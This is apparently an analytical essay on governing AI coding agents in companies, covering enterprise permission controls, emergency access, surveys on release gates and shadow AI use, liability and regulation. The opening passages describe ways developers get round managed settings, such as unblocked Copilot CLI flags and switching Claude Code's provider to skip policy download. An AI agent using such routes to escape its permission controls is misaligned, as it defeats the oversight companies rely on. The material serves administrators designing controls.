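GitHub added its control on bypassing permissions in June 2026 (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). It covers Copilot CLI and the VS Code editor. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* explains that in Copilot CLI it blocks `--yolo` and `--allow-all` but leaves `--allow-all-tools` and `--allow-all-paths` available. A developer who finds the first two blocked may well try the others. In July, GitHub (2026) extended its central settings to the Copilot app and cloud agent, and warned that any client that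 a company's policy doesn't cover is a gap.

These controls can also fail to load. Codex starts without its requirements if it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch a new one from OpenAI. Claude Code can do the same on a machine that has never received its company's settings, unless an administrator has configured it to exit instead. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls downloading settings this way "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because a developer on a computer the company doesn't manage can get around it without administrator rights. For example, pointing Claude Code at a different model provider skips the download. Anthropic considers it more secure for a company to install the settings on machines it manages, because the operating system can then protect the file.

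A firm block needs an emergency route, or people will keep an administrator's password to get around it. Suppose the shop's payment system fails at 02:00 on a Sunday, and the developer on call wants a coding agent to inspect and restart forty services without stopping to ask. She requests emergency access, gives a reason, and gets a looser policy for two hours. The system alerts her manager and records every command. On Monday a colleague reads the record, checks that the access has ended, and asks whether she should have needed it. If developers use the emergency route every week, their normal permissions are probably too narrow.

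Current products support parts of this. Codex administrators can give different groups different requirements, so the shop could add the developer to an emergency group for two hours. That group's rule would have to come first in the list, because Codex applies only the first rule that matches a user. Anthropic's central console applies one policy to the whole organisation, so the shop would have to install a different settings file on her machine. Anthropic's audit log records who changed a central setting, on which device, and what the old and new values were. The shop would need a separate log of what the agent did.

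### How many companies have gates

The most direct figures come from Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026), a survey of 700 technology professionals in five countries, all at large companies already deploying AI agents. Of the respondents, 74% were confident their testing would catch a failure serious enough to affect live users, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release.

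Harness's 19% counts only gates with "no exceptions", so a company that let the refund agent through with a signed exception might not have qualified. Another question covered organisations that moved agent changes into live use. Of these, 30% had an automated check against a fixed standard, 28% had a person apply the same checklist each time, 31% reviewed changes without a fixed standard, and 11% had no formal process. Depending on the definition, between about a fifth and three fifths of these companies had a gate.

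Many changes also bypass the standard pipeline, so even a perfect release gate would not check them. On average, organisations sent 53% of agent-related changes through a standard pipeline, and 37% of organisations sent fewer than half.

Confidence in testing had little to do with having a strict gate. Harness reports that roughly 80% of the confident organisations lacked one, so about 20% had one. Since 19% of all organisations had one, the share among the less confident must have been about 16%.

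Harness sells tools for testing and releasing software, so it benefits if companies conclude they need more gates. Its report (Harness, 2026) suggests that makeshift tools and inconsistent standards are the most likely source of the incidents respondents described, but it doesn't compare incident rates at companies with and without gates. Harness asked about both incidents and gates, so it could presumably make that comparison.

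The Cequence survey found a similar gap between trust and enforcement. The research firm EMA asked 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 94% trusted that their agents didn't have too much access, but a third enforced that limit. The survey also found that 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, while most of the others relied on periodic reviews or permissions set once at the start. Cequence sells this kind of authorisation check, and its co-founder presented the product as the answer to the survey's findings, Global Security Mag reports.

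Both surveys rely on companies' descriptions of their own controls, and a missing control doesn't always mean misplaced confidence. For example, an agent that can only read one table may need no check when it acts. The missing gates are harder to excuse, because 74% of Harness's respondents relied on tests that, at most of their companies, couldn't reliably stop a release.

### When strict gates push work elsewhere

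A gate that takes too long may make the company less secure. If each new tool for the approved coding agent needs three days of review, a developer with a Friday deadline can use a different agent on her own account and laptop, where the company has no logs, no sandbox and no way to revoke access.

In *AI Code, Security, and Trust*, a 2023 survey by Snyk, which sells tools that scan code, 23.1% of the 537 respondents said developers in their organisation bypassed security policies "all the time" to use AI code completion. Another 31.8% said "most of the time" and 25% said "some of the time". CSO reported this as nearly eight in ten coders bypassing policy, but the respondents, who all worked in technology roles, were describing their organisations. In a company of 200 developers, a few persistent rule-breakers would be enough for everyone to answer "some of the time". The survey also didn't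 compare companies with strict and lenient policies, so it can't show that strictness caused the bypassing.

More recent evidence is thin. AI Data & Analytics Network's *AI-generated code surges as governance lags* describes a survey of more than 1,500 people by the security company Checkmarx, in which 20% of organisations forbade AI coding assistants. The article doesn't report how many developers at those organisations used them anyway, and many companies wouldn't know. In the Harness survey, 77% were confident they had a complete list of their agents and models, but only 44% ran software that looks for unlisted ones. In the interviews behind *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, some employees who couldn't work with a rule invented their own substitute. That makes the objection plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much AI work moves elsewhere when a gate gets stricter.

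The damage depends on how much work moves and how risky it becomes. Suppose a gate prevents 80% of the harm from work that passes through it, and that work done outside the approved tools causes *r* times as much harm as it did before the gate. If a share *s* of the work moves outside, the gate still reduces total harm as long as

0.2 × (1 − *s*) + *r* × *s* < 1

If unapproved work is twice as harmful, the gate helps until about 44% of the work bypasses it. If unapproved work is five times as harmful, the gate helps only until about 17% does. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a good gate can still help when some work bypasses it, and that a company should put its most dangerous work, such as anything with access to payments, on the approved route first.

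The usual reply to the objection is to make the approved route the quicker one. The refund team's developer would have little reason to use her own agent if it needed an afternoon of setup and the approved one came with a working sandbox, test data and access to the practice payment service. Automated checks that take ten minutes would hardly delay a Friday launch. OpenAI partly takes this approach in its own use of Codex. According to its *Running Codex safely*, Codex must stay in its sandbox, but automatic review handles approval requests, and the network policy lets it reach expected sites without requesting approval.

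Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026), a survey about code that sets up servers and networks, offers some support. It sorts organisations into four groups by how ready they are for AI. In the best-prepared group, the "Pioneers", 86% used AI to write such code, compared with 69% in the least prepared, the "Exposed". Strong controls therefore didn't stop companies from using AI. Help Net Security's *Most teams will ship AI-written infrastructure code with little review* adds that a meaningful share of Pioneers had no AI-caused incidents in the past year, whereas almost every Exposed organisation had at least one. It concludes that developers "take the governed path when it is the easy path".

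Spacelift sells a platform for managing this kind of code, and its survey doesn't really test that lesson. The 406 respondents were IT and platform leaders, not the developers who choose between routes, and the report gives no figures for how long the approved route took or how many people avoided it. Pioneers were nearly eighteen times as likely as others to have a formal AI policy, but an AI-readiness index probably includes such policies in its score. Pioneers may also have larger budgets and better engineers. There is stronger evidence that people keep protective defaults that take little effort, though it comes from sign-in checks and file storage. A company could test the idea directly by giving half its teams a faster approved route and counting the unapproved agents on its network a few months later.

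### Who should bear the loss

If the agent sends $5,000 to strangers, someone has to cover the loss. The developer who switched off the guardrail is a poor choice, because she didn't set the deadline and has the least money. Developers who expect punishment will also stop recording exceptions, since each record would be evidence against them. The shop can reasonably discipline a developer who hides a bypass or uses an emergency route without cause, but if she recorded her decision openly, the person who approved it should be held responsible.

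That is usually a manager, who can move the date, drop a feature or pay for more help. Charging wrong refunds to the budget of whoever signs the exception gives that person a reason to read it. If the shop compensated everyone for a data theft and charged the team the full amount, the safeguards would be worth more to the team than a week's delay costs, so the team would wait.

Many companies haven't settled who that person is. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that the security department had lead responsibility at 28% of organisations, development at 21% and IT at 19%. In the Harness survey, only 30% recorded each agent's owner in a central inventory, and 8% used a text file stored with the code. When ownership is unclear, developers may see risks as somebody else's responsibility, as they seemed to in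 the IBM interviews.

The shop as a whole should bear its customers' losses, since it chose to let an agent pay out money and the customers had no say. Its supplier should pay for faults the shop couldn't have found or fixed, such as a refund tool that ignores its own limit. It would be unfair to charge the supplier if the shop had removed the limit. A log of who changed which setting and a recorded exception that both sides could read would help settle such disputes.

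### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of this responsibility on suppliers. It applies to software and hardware products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Where the product's risks make it relevant, the manufacturer must provide a secure default configuration and let the user reset the product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

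Under the Act, a manufacturer also has to assess the product's security risks, use the assessment in design and development, and document it, which comes close to compulsory threat modelling. It has to protect the product against unauthorised access. If it decides that one of the Act's security requirements doesn't apply, it has to justify this in the technical documentation, much as the refund team justified its exception, but the Act doesn't require an expiry date.

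Under the timetable in the adopted text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The duty of secure default configuration applies from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives manufacturers a reason to take care, but a fine doesn't compensate the shop's customers.

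The Act doesn't specify whether an agent needs approval prompts, a sandbox or a $100 refund limit to count as secure by default, and it doesn't stop a customer from switching the protection off. It would cover a refund tool that a vendor sells as software to install, but not an agent that the shop builds for its own use, because the shop isn't selling it. It also generally doesn't cover an online service that runs entirely on a supplier's servers, unless the service is part of a product.

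Official guidance on agents covers more situations but is not binding. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its firmest advice, as summarised in PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026), is never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. The guidance also addresses deadline pressure, at least indirectly. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes its advice that organisations prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

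*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says organisations "must" anticipate what could go wrong, and suggests that they consider lower-risk ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value. The shop, for example, might use an ordinary refund form with fixed rules. But the NSA only encourages organisations to adopt the measures, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*. The shop can make them binding on itself by adding them to its release gate, and on its supplier by writing them into the contract. The ten connected shops could also make the measures binding on one another, which would give each of them a better reason to pay for protection.
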